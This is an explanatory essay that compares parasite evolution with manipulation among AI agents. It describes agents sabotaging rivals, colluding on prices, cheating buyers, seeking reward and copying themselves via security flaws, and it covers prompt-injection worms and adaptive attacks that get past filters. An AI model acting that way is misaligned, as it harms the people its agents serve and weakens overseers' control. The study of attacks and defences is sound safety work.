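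### How much harm a parasite should do

Parasites also differ in how much they harm their hosts. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* contrasts the trade-off hypothesis with an older view that parasites always evolve to become mild because a dead host is no use to them. Under the trade-off hypothesis, a parasite that multiplies faster infects more new hosts per day but does more damage, so it has fewer days to infect them.

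Virulence, α, is the extra death rate that the parasite causes. Following the formula in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a parasite's success is its rate of transmission multiplied by the duration of the infection. (With enough hosts available, this gives the reproduction number.) If hosts die of other causes at rate μ and never recover, an infection lasts 1/(μ + α) on average. Suppose that transmission rises as the square root of virulence, so that each further increase in harm adds less. Then:

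spread ∝ √α / (μ + α)

To find the peak, differentiate with respect to α and set the result to zero. The numerator of the derivative gives:

(μ + α) / (2√α) − √α = 0

Multiplying by 2√α gives μ + α = 2α, so α = μ. The parasite does best when it doubles its host's death rate. With μ = 0.02 per day:

| Virulence α | Transmission, √α | Average duration in days, 1/(μ + α) | Spread (the product) |
|---|---|---|---|
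| 0.005 | 0.071 | 40 | 2.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 25 | 3.54 |
| 0.08 | 0.283 | 10 | 2.83 |

Compared with the parasite that spreads most, one that is a quarter as deadly or four times as deadly spreads 20% less. The model also predicts that parasites should be more harmful in hosts that tend to die young from other causes, because a higher background death rate (μ) raises the deadliness (α) at which a parasite spreads most.

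The result depends heavily on the square root. If transmission rises as α to some power *k* below 1, the peak is at α = kμ/(1 − k). With *k* = 0.5 this gives μ, but with *k* = 0.9 it gives 9μ. If transmission rises in direct proportion to virulence, there is no peak, and selection favours the deadliest parasite possible, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes. Most models assume a curve that flattens out, but *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* reports that few experiments have tested that assumption.

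Some evidence supports a virulence trade-off. The first came from myxoma virus in rabbits, according to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, although researchers originally described the trade-off as being between killing the host and letting it recover. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that strains of a bacterium that causes swollen eyes in birds had the highest estimated fitness when they caused intermediate swelling. But swelling is only a stand-in for deaths. The number of bacteria also had little direct effect on transmission, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that faster multiplication causes both the harm and the spread.

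The model does worse for parasites that reach new hosts through the environment. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of such parasites and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. The ant fungus shows why we shouldn't expect one. It releases spores only after its host dies, so killing the host doesn't stop it from spreading.

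The formula also assumes one strain per host. A mild strain that shares a host with a more virulent one gains little from its mildness, because the virulent strain kills the host early.

### Two parasites in one host

Parasites that share a host can also conflict over how it behaves. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, and then has to get into a fish. For about its first ten days it can't survive in a fish, so it does better if the copepod keeps still and goes unnoticed. After that, it does better if a fish eats the copepod.

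In *When parasites disagree*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) created this conflict by infecting copepods with one tapeworm and adding another a week later. For several days, only the older worm was ready to infect a fish. The researchers dropped the copepods' container 3 mm to imitate a failed predator attack, then recorded how much the animals moved.

If each worm had acted as it does alone, the copepods' activity should have fallen between the levels seen with either worm alone. Instead, copepods with both worms moved about as much as those with only the older worm, and significantly more than those with only the younger one. Size didn't seem to explain this, because two younger worms, with about the same combined volume as one older worm, made no detectable difference. Copepods with two worms ready to infect a fish were more active than those with one.

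Hafer and Milinski call the first result sabotage because the older worm suppresses the younger one's manipulation, but their data don't show how. In this experiment, copepods with only one older worm were no more active than uninfected ones, so the suppression returned the host to normal rather than driving it into danger. They suggest that the older worm may use the same mechanism that switches off its own early manipulation. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the mechanism needn't have evolved for sabotage. Double infections are rare in nature, so selection for a mechanism specific to sabotage would probably be weak.

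One parasite doesn't always completely sabotage another's manipulation of their host. In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (2016), Hafer and Milinski paired the tapeworm with a roundworm that has similar needs. A roundworm that was ready to infect a fish completely overrode younger parasites of either species, but a tapeworm at the same stage only partly overrode a young roundworm.

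The same researchers studied how manipulation works using a conflict between parasites in sticklebacks, the tapeworm's next host. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites* (2015) concludes that draining the fish's energy is enough to manipulate it, because a hungry fish takes more risks. The parasite benefits without sending any special signal, much as in the sick wasp example.

### How hosts defend themselves

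Avoiding infection is often the easiest defence. The Thai carpenter ants pick up the fungus on the forest floor, and *Graveyards on the move* (2009) found that their trails rarely reach it. The paper suggests that the ants may give up some access to food to reduce the risk of losing workers. This is still a hypothesis, since trails through the canopy could have other advantages.

If avoidance fails, hosts can remove the parasite. Social insects do this collectively. The ants that Loreto and colleagues studied, for example, removed most of the infected bodies in their nest. But this hardly keeps the fungus away from the colony, because the fungus kills ants outside the nest. All 17 nests in the study area had infected dead ants close by, and four that the researchers followed lost an average of 14.5 ants a month in the immediate surroundings.

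A host could also let the parasite in but make its behaviour harder to control. Del Giudice argues that biologists have neglected this possibility, and that millions of years of manipulation may have shaped how nervous systems work. He sorts the possible defences into four kinds, each of which a parasite might overcome:

| Defence | Possible example | Possible answer by the parasite |
|---|---|---|
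| Restrict access to the brain | The blood-brain barrier, which keeps out many cells and chemicals | Enter at weak spots, or act on hormones from outside |
| Make manipulation costly | Signals that require large amounts of a substance | Get the host to make the substance |
| Make signals complex | Combinations of chemicals, or carefully timed pulses | Interfere at another point, such as the host's genes |
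| Make behaviour robust | Several circuits that do the same job | Attack a process on which all of them depend |

Because hosts are usually much larger than their parasites, they can defend themselves by requiring more of a chemical to trigger a response. If a nerve cell needs ten times as much before it responds, the host can make the extra amount, but a microbe may not be able to. Del Giudice points out that most known manipulators act indirectly, by changing how much of a chemical the host itself makes or breaks down. The jewel wasp is an exception because it injects dopamine or similar substances straight into a cockroach's brain, but it still fits the argument because it is nearly as big as the cockroach.

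Some hosts may be easier to control than others because their internal signaling is simpler. Injecting serotonin alone is enough to make small crustaceans behave as if they had parasitic worms, but raising dopamine in rodents doesn't reproduce the attraction to cats that *Toxoplasma* reportedly causes. Signals that vary between individuals could also protect hosts, because a parasite that adapts to one host's signals gets worse at reading the next one's. Birds that cuckoos exploit similarly vary the markings on their eggs, which makes a cuckoo's egg easier to spot.

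Del Giudice acknowledges that these ideas are speculative. Timed pulses also save energy and resist noise, and duplicate circuits protect against injury, so their existence doesn't show that parasites caused them. Defences also have drawbacks. Every extra chemical or receptor can fail, and a defence that works well enough to make parasites change tactics may then become useless.

Finally, a host can tolerate an infection by limiting the harm without reducing the number of parasites. This helps the individual, but the trade-off model suggests that the benefit may not last. Suppose that all hosts evolve to suffer half as much from a given level of exploitation, *x*. Transmission is still √x, but virulence is now x/2, so spread is proportional to √x / (μ + x/2). This peaks at x = 2μ, so the parasite evolves to exploit its hosts twice as hard, and their extra death rate returns to μ. Any host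 without the tolerance would now die of the infection at twice that rate.

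## Whether the comparison with parasites holds for AI agents

Parasites evolved to manipulate their hosts without planning to. AI agents could come to manipulate each other in the same way, but only if they meet the conditions for natural selection. Something must be copied, the copies must differ in ways that they pass on, and some variants must leave more copies than others. To resemble a parasite, the thing being copied must also spread at the expense of whatever carries it.

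### What spreads and what selects

At least four things spread by copying among AI agents. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| What spreads | Where variation comes from | What decides which variants spread | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Agents reword them or attackers edit them | Whether recipients obey and forward them | Seconds to minutes |
| Tactics | People and models invent them | Whether they work and someone reuses them | One negotiation or attack |
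| Agent configurations (prompts, tools, saved notes) | Developers, users and agents edit them | Which ones firms and users keep | Days to months |
| Models | Training changes their behaviour | Training rewards, then developers' and customers' choices | Weeks to months |

Self-replicating messages look most like parasites. The one on Microsoft's platform spread while harming the principals of the agents that carried it. But a message that every agent repeats word for word can't adapt. In the experiments described earlier, people or attacking models made the improvements, as when a researcher reworded the harmful rules that Ash had refused. Selection could improve messages instead if agents changed them slightly when forwarding them, but this would require far more than the six agents in Microsoft's test.

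Models and configurations fit the comparison less well, because what an agent takes from its victim doesn't directly produce more agents. If a dealer's agent cheats a buyer, the dealer gets the money. The agent spreads only if the dealer or other firms respond by deploying more agents like it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the score a developer gives an agent and the number of descendants the agent leaves.

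The same paper uses a version of the Price equation, which splits the change in how common a trait is into two parts. Selection changes the trait's share because some variants leave more copies. Transmission changes it because copies can differ from their parents. Here is an invented example with 100 sales agents, of which 20 are manipulative:

1. Firms make an average of 1.5 copies of each manipulative agent and one copy of each honest agent. That gives 30 manipulative copies out of 110, so selection raises the manipulative share from 20% to 27.3%.
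2. Before release, developers retrain the copies, which makes 40% of the manipulative ones honest. That leaves 18 out of 110, so transmission lowers the share to 16.4%.

Manipulation pays in this example and still becomes rarer. Evidence that manipulative agents earn more therefore can't show by itself that they will spread.

### Two routes to manipulation

Selection acts on results, so it can favour a deceptive habit that no agent or developer intended. A capable agent can also work out for itself that a lie would help it, even if that lie was never selected for and no earlier agent has faced the situation.

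In 2026, people debated whether the comparison with parasites applied to chatbot personas that seemed to spread from user to user. Those who saw the personas as parasites argued that observers should study how they spread rather than what they say they want, because a persona that sincerely wants to cooperate can still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. A critic objected that a general reasoner can choose to be parasitic, adopting a parasitic tactic when it serves its goals and dropping it when it doesn't.

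An evolved habit should appear even where it doesn't benefit the agent, whereas a reasoned tactic should change as soon as the incentives do. The Rust agent's proposal for a performance contest on the shared server fits the pattern of a reasoned tactic, because the agent reasoned privately about which measure would favour it. The Gemini sellers always opened at the same price, above even the monopoly level, which looks more like a habit, although nobody has shown that selection produced it.

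The routes can also combine. An agent could think of a tactic during one negotiation and save it in a file that other agents reuse, and the firms with the best results could spread that file. Biological parasites can't do this. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems able to evolve could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a beneficial mutation. An arms race between agents could therefore be much faster than one between cuckoos and their hosts.

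### Programs that evolved to fight

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model's inventions with selection in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. Much like a language model's input, this memory doesn't distinguish instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, for example with an instruction that stops any process that runs it.

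The experiment worked as follows:

1. It started with a single warrior.
2. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The model had a short manual for the game's programming language but saw no results from earlier battles.
3. A simulator ran each candidate against the champions of earlier rounds. At every time step, the surviving warriors shared a fixed reward, so each one gained by lasting longer and by eliminating the others.
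4. The search sorted candidates by how they behaved, such as how much memory they used, and kept the best of each type. This preserved unusual programs that might lead to better ones.
5. The best candidate became the new champion, and the next round began.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors that people had written:

| Warriors | Result against the human-written warriors |
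|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution | Defeated 1.7% on average |
| The best set of eight written without evolution | At least one of the eight defeated 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors together | At least one defeated or tied with 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior | Defeated or tied with 27.9% on average |

Evolution produced a specialist for almost every opponent, but a typical specialist did badly against the rest. In 96 longer runs with more rounds, the champions gradually got better against human-written warriors they had not trained on. This means they were doing more than keeping pace with their rivals, which is what the Red Queen hypothesis describes. Champions from different runs also grew more alike in behavior, though their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, but the convergence was weak and visible only across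 many runs.

Some champions formed cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to fight as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest. Fighting older opponents therefore made it harder for an old trick to work again.

The experiment shows that a model with little skill at a game can produce strong attackers if something selects among its attempts. It doesn't show that competition leads agents to exploit each other, because the game rewarded destroying opponents and didn't allow deals. The warriors were also short programs that couldn't be persuaded, and old champions never adapted to new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve together, which would be closer to real markets.

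### Which traits spread in training

A kind of selection also happens during a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside the model that affects its actions, and describes these patterns as gaining or losing influence in this process.

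Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

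For example, if a model makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets only ten chances, but a general habit of working out what the grader wants can pay off in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

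The starting point still matters a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour will change from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternative. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour and *g* its advantage in score. Training compares each attempt with the average, so the behaviour scores g(1 − π) above average and the alternative scores gπ below it. Multiplying each by how often it occurs gives the same number, gπ(1 − π), which pushes the behaviour up and the alternative down. If *L* is the logarithm of the odds, π/(1 − π), then:

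dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here the constant κη describes how fast the model learns. Converting odds back to shares adds another factor of π(1 − π), so the share grows in proportion to π²(1 − π)². A behaviour seen in half of all attempts therefore spreads about 640 times faster than an equally advantageous one seen in 1%. In the standard model of natural selection, the ratio is only about 25. By this formula, training is slow to pick up manipulation that the model rarely tries, but can quickly amplify a form it already uses often.

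Evidence is mixed on whether training produces reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right.

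A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily hostile to other agents. It would have a reason to manipulate them if its training scored negotiations by profit and didn't penalise lies. Training can also discourage deception. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness into a model's broader training. The model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking that were unlike the training tasks, and it became harder to steer toward harm.

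### The dispute over evolution in AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour selfish AIs. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that selection can act on software but denies that it must produce selfishness. Selection produced both wolves and dogs, but people controlled which dogs bred. Boudry thinks companies, regulators and consumers have similarly domesticated AI by preferring obedient and helpful systems. The danger would come from "feral" AIs that reproduce without human control.

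In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think some current methods are moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce more descendants. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine success.

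They also disagree about how much breeding contributes to safety. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry points to chess programs, which now play far better than humans but are no harder to control. That is a weak comparison for agents that negotiate or run code, because a chess program can only choose moves.

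Another of their objections, more relevant to competing agents, is that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry answers that these are still human breeders with human aims, so the harm comes from bad intentions rather than blind evolution.

This answer is relevant to the worry that AI will escape human control altogether, but it does little to help a buyer whose agent has been cheated. When agents exploit each other, who does the selecting matters more than whether a human does it. People bred guard dogs to be loyal to their owners and hostile to strangers. A firm that keeps whichever sales agent earns most could likewise produce a manipulative agent that is perfectly obedient to the firm.

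Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge an AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws. The experiments show that AI systems can reproduce on their own, but not that their descendants vary and compete, which evolution would also require. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is otherwise hard to apply.

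Both sides would ban self-replicating agents in the wild. They also agree that any attempt to wipe out such agents would select for the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race with no final winner, like the one with computer viruses, while Müller and colleagues think the stakes are too high to wait and see.

### Weak defences against rare attacks

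The best-supported prediction from the comparison with parasites is the rare-enemy effect, in which agents defend themselves poorly against attacks that seldom occur. Whimsical strategies sometimes worked on models that resisted ordinary sales tricks, and the specialists in Core War were similarly weak against opponents they had not met. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) likewise argue that safety filters can fit the best-known attack too closely and stay fragile against others. They propose testing each defence against a population of attackers, but report no experiments.

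These cases show that defences are weak against unfamiliar attacks, which differs slightly from what the biology predicts. Some birds accept cuckoo eggs because checking for them does more harm than good when cuckoos are rare. An agent may fail only because its developers never thought of the attack, even if a simple rule, such as a ban on selling at a loss, would have stopped it.

The cost argument applies better to defences such as asking a person to check unusual claims. If a check costs $1, an attack causes a $200 loss, and checking stops half of attacks, then checking saves money only when more than 1% of messages are attacks. An attacker who uses a trick sparingly could stay below that level. Unlike birds, though, agents can all get a new defence at once, as soon as a developer notices the problem and updates the model.

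### Milder harm in lasting relationships

Parasites that depend on a living host can lose by harming it too much. A manipulator that expects many more deals with the same victim should likewise take less from each. Imagine a seller's agent that overcharges by *x* dollars per deal. After each deal, the relationship ends with probability *b* for unrelated reasons, and with a further probability of x²/10,000 because the buyer notices. The agent's expected total gain is:

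x / (b + x²/10,000)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 100√b.

| Chance that the relationship ends anyway, b | Best overcharge per deal | Expected number of deals | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | 50 | $500 |
| 25% | $50 | 2 | $100 |

Shorter relationships make larger overcharges more profitable here. This result depends on the chance of discovery rising more than proportionally with the overcharge, *x*. If it rose only in direct proportion, the agent would always do best by taking as much as it could, just as the deadliest parasite does best when transmission rises in proportion to virulence.

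The evidence from AI agents is indirect. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the prospect of future rounds made sellers less aggressive toward each other and worse for their customers, but Anthropic's agents betrayed each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither experiment measured how much one agent manipulates another. A better test would vary only the number of deals that a seller's agent expects to make with the same buyer, then count the agent's lies and measure how much they cost the buyer.

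A lasting relationship also requires the victim to remember past dealings. If a buyer's agent starts every session without memory, a seller's agent can treat each deal as the first, no matter how long their principals have done business together.

### Rivals that spoil each other's manipulation

Tapeworms with conflicting needs can suppress each other's effects on a shared host. The closest parallel among AI agents is the sabotage between Claude agents on the shared server, but those agents were competing for a machine rather than for control of another agent. Programs in Core War also destroy each other, but the game rewards them for doing so.

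A direct test would give one agent two injected messages with opposite aims, such as messages from two furniture dealers, and compare their combined effect with the effect of each alone. The messages might cancel out, as when the older tapeworm returned its host to normal behaviour. The agent might instead obey whichever message came last, or become useless to its principal, much as the contested server sometimes did.

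Competition between manipulators could also lead each to exploit its target more heavily, as it can with parasites that share a host. A dealer's agent has less reason to preserve a buyer's trust if a rival is about to exhaust the buyer's budget. Rival manipulators could therefore undo the benefit of lasting relationships.

### Where customers' choices push

The experiments provide some evidence that AI agents tend toward exploitation. Agents sabotaged rivals and kept prices high without being told to, and training on varied tasks may favour models that pursue whatever gets rewarded. But Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended the server conflict with a truce, so competition didn't determine the outcome. None of these experiments followed a population of commercial agents over many generations as customers chose among them. The evidence is more consistent with agents exploiting others when doing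 so is easy and helps with their task than with a population evolving toward exploitation.

Customers could encourage or discourage manipulation by agents. They choose agents that serve them well, and a firm may not mind if its agent misleads outsiders. But customers will also prefer agents that are hard to fool. Developers that sell the same model to buyers and sellers have a reason to discourage cheating, because their customers would be cheating each other. If honesty learned on some tasks carries over to others, as OpenAI's results suggest, users who reward agents for being honest with them may also make those agents more honest with strangers.

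Customers can reward honesty only if they can recognise it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a way to think about what happens when they sometimes can't. It models a lineage, such as all the deployed copies of one model family, whose copies follow the same policy and face the same conditions in each generation. Only copies that do what those conditions reward leave descendants. Suppose that conditions reward honesty in 95% of generations and undetected manipulation in the other 5%. If a share *f* of the copies manipulate, long-run growth depends on:

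0.95 × ln(1 − f) + 0.05 × ln(f)

This is highest at f = 5%, so some manipulation persists even though customers nearly always reward honesty. The result relies on the harsh assumption that honest copies leave no descendants in the bad generations. If they left even half as many as the manipulators, the best share of manipulators would be zero.

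## Defences and how well they have worked in tests

Customers may come to reward agents that resist manipulation, but a firm that deploys an agent today needs more direct protection. It can check messages before the agent reads them, change how the agent reacts to them, or arrange its deals so that lying earns less than telling the truth.

### Checks on messages between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator coordinates the work, and the other agents retrieve filings, run calculations, check compliance and so on. The defences were:

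- **Signed messages with provenance.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of who contributed to it. Agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- **Cleaning of inputs.** A program checks the format and length of every message, and a classifier looks for instructions where there should only be data.
- **Tools limited by role.** The agent that retrieves documents can't run code, for example, whatever its prompt contains.
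- **Detection of odd traffic.** A monitor flags messages that don't fit the expected pattern of who writes to whom, and how often.

Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of injection with 50 texts each, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its role. They ran everything on three models from 2024 and reported the worst result for each kind. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, by the route of the attack:

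| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning of inputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of odd traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

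The paper reports that combining the defences cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The last row of its table averages about 3.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, the combination did far better than any single defence, because each defence on its own left at least one route of attack almost as open as before.

The result for signed messages is hard to interpret. A signature proves who sent a message, but an agent that has obeyed an injection can still sign its next message. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents this attack, but the record of contributors may account for most of the protection. In the Google repository, a signature would have correctly shown that adk-bot posted the summons, but only a record of contributors could have shown that the text came from an outsider.

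Such a record is also easy to lose. *APEX* (2026) points out that a label on text has to survive the model's own summaries and rewording. In one of Microsoft Research's attacks, a researcher told an agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back. The agent wrote its own friendly questions, which gave no sign of who wanted the information, and the other agent revealed its principal's medical schedule and emergency contact.

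Checking one important value may be easier than tracing a whole message. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defence that compares the destination of a payment or shared file with the user's task and with structured data from the agent's tools. The defence stopped every standard attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and added less than half a second per task.

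Another approach is to have a model judge whether each message serves the original goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, got past such checks even when the judge was an advanced model. They propose ControlValve, which maps which agents may call which others and blocks all other calls. This would probably have stopped Google's triage agent from calling the more powerful one.

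In the six-agent test, the four defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 29% of jobs would have at least one false alarm.

All six agents also worked for the same owner. A firm can clean its own agent's inputs and limit the agent's tools without anyone's help, but rival firms would have to agree on a system for signing messages, and a rival could still sign a false message.

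### Slowing the spread

The chance of compliance is one of the factors in the reproduction number, *R*, so a fall from 31.2% to 4.2% cuts *R* by about 87%. Whether this stops a self-replicating message depends on how many agents each infected agent reaches:

| Invented case | Messages per infected agent | R at 31.2% | R at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private messages in each of three rounds | 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
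| One post to a group of 20 other agents | 20 | 6.2 | 0.84 |
| One post to a forum of 100 other agents | 100 | 31 | 4.2 |

The defences would stop the spread in the first two cases but not on the forum. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) likewise argues that, among simulated traders, making attacks ten times less successful has no net effect if ten times as many agents read each message.

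These values of *R* are rough because an agent in the six-agent test could act outside its role without passing anything on. If the 1.2% rate for messages between agents is the right one to use, an infected agent would have to reach more than 83 others for the message to spread.

A platform can also reduce the other factors. Rate limits lower the number of contacts per step, and quarantine shortens the time an infected agent stays active. A hop limit stops a message after it passes through a fixed number of agents. With *R* = 3 and a limit of two hops, one infected agent leads to at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 infections on average, including its own.

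Microsoft Research proposed all three measures after attacking its internal platform, but hasn't reported testing them. The platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between forum posts. The wait didn't hold back the self-replicating message, which passed directly from agent to agent, so a rate limit has to cover every channel. Hop limits have the same weakness as provenance records, because a platform may treat a reworded message as new and restart the count.

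Quarantine may have to be very fast. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw agents and uses the attack's measured success rates to model its spread among 40,000 agents. If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and operators clean half of the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of the agents, depending on their language model, would still be infected in the long run because cleaned agents keep getting reinfected. If each infected agent contacts only one other per cycle, the same clean-up rate ends the outbreak.

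Operators may have to clean files as well as agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that could not message each other but whose users shared documents. Text from a poisoned document entered an assistant's memory and then the documents it wrote. In groups of 30, assistants infected early on each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so resetting the assistants' memories would not have ended the outbreak.

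A fifth of the infected assistants caused 69% of the infections, and the three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their group. Screening the most widely read documents could therefore prevent many infections. If it prevented all of that 69%, an *R* of 2.1 would fall to about 0.65.

The same study tested an off-the-shelf classifier on the assistants' memories. It flagged every infected memory, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. However, nobody had designed the attack to evade the classifier.

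### Warnings and false memories

An agent that receives a malicious message may still refuse to obey it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal more likely in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker told one agent to start a reaction that would cause an explosion, and the agents could pass the order on.

The researchers gave some agents a warning in their prompt and others a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated attack, such as an urgent order to send the laboratory's microscopes to a strange address. In a separate test, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

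| What the agents had | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to watch for attacks | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to watch for attacks and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The paper's abstract says these defences tend to reduce cooperation, but its results show this only for the warnings. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence and 16.7% with the stronger warning. The false memories had almost no effect on cooperation, perhaps because a single example of an attack gives an agent less reason than a warning does to suspect everything else.

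The best vaccine still allowed an explosion in a tenth of the runs. With 180 runs per row, the differences between the four defences could be mostly due to chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

How well a warning works depends on the model. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that when agents were told not to obey text from their tools, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of test cases on Gemma 4 and 26% on gpt-oss, which did not follow the rule. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph about provenance to their defenders' prompts, and it helped mainly Gemini.

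*AgentWorm* compared warnings with controls outside the model. Its attack wrote itself into an OpenClaw agent's instruction file, ran a harmful command and spread to other agents. All three steps succeeded in 65% of trials without a defence and in 37% with the strongest warning the researchers found in public templates. The warning often failed because it was in the same file as the injected instruction, and the model treated both as equally authoritative.

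Blocking commands prevented the harmful action but hardly affected the spread, because the agents could still edit their instruction files and message each other. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards file changes after each session, stopped all three steps in every trial. Preventing infection seems to work better than resisting it afterwards.

A sandbox also prevents the agent from making useful lasting changes to its files, which may be why people avoid it. None of the 36 backed-up configurations and 14 active deployments that the researchers found on GitHub used one. Stricter settings can be time-consuming for operators. One spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then switched to a weaker setting.

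### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an injection until it works. Paul and Nandy revised texts that failed in early rounds to get past the warnings in the agents' prompts, but not to get past the four new defences. Their 4.2% figure is therefore probably too low for a determined attacker.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much difference adaptation makes. Their attacker is a language model that learns only whether each injection succeeded. It looks at the best attempts so far, guesses why others failed, and writes a new one, for six rounds. The table gives the share of test cases in which a GPT-4o mini agent carried out the attacker's task:

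| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Same | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack, probably because it had learned to recognise the usual wording. Adapted attacks succeeded most often when users left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. They got past PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified exactly what to do. An attacker can write the injection as one more item on the list, without any suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

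Defences that limit what an agent can do held up better, because they don't depend on detecting the attack. Two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker as long as the rules are right. But CaMeL reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models, while ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut ordinary task completion by a quarter to a half and still let many adapted attacks through.

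A defence can also score well because the model was already resistant. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so even a useless defence would have scored well.

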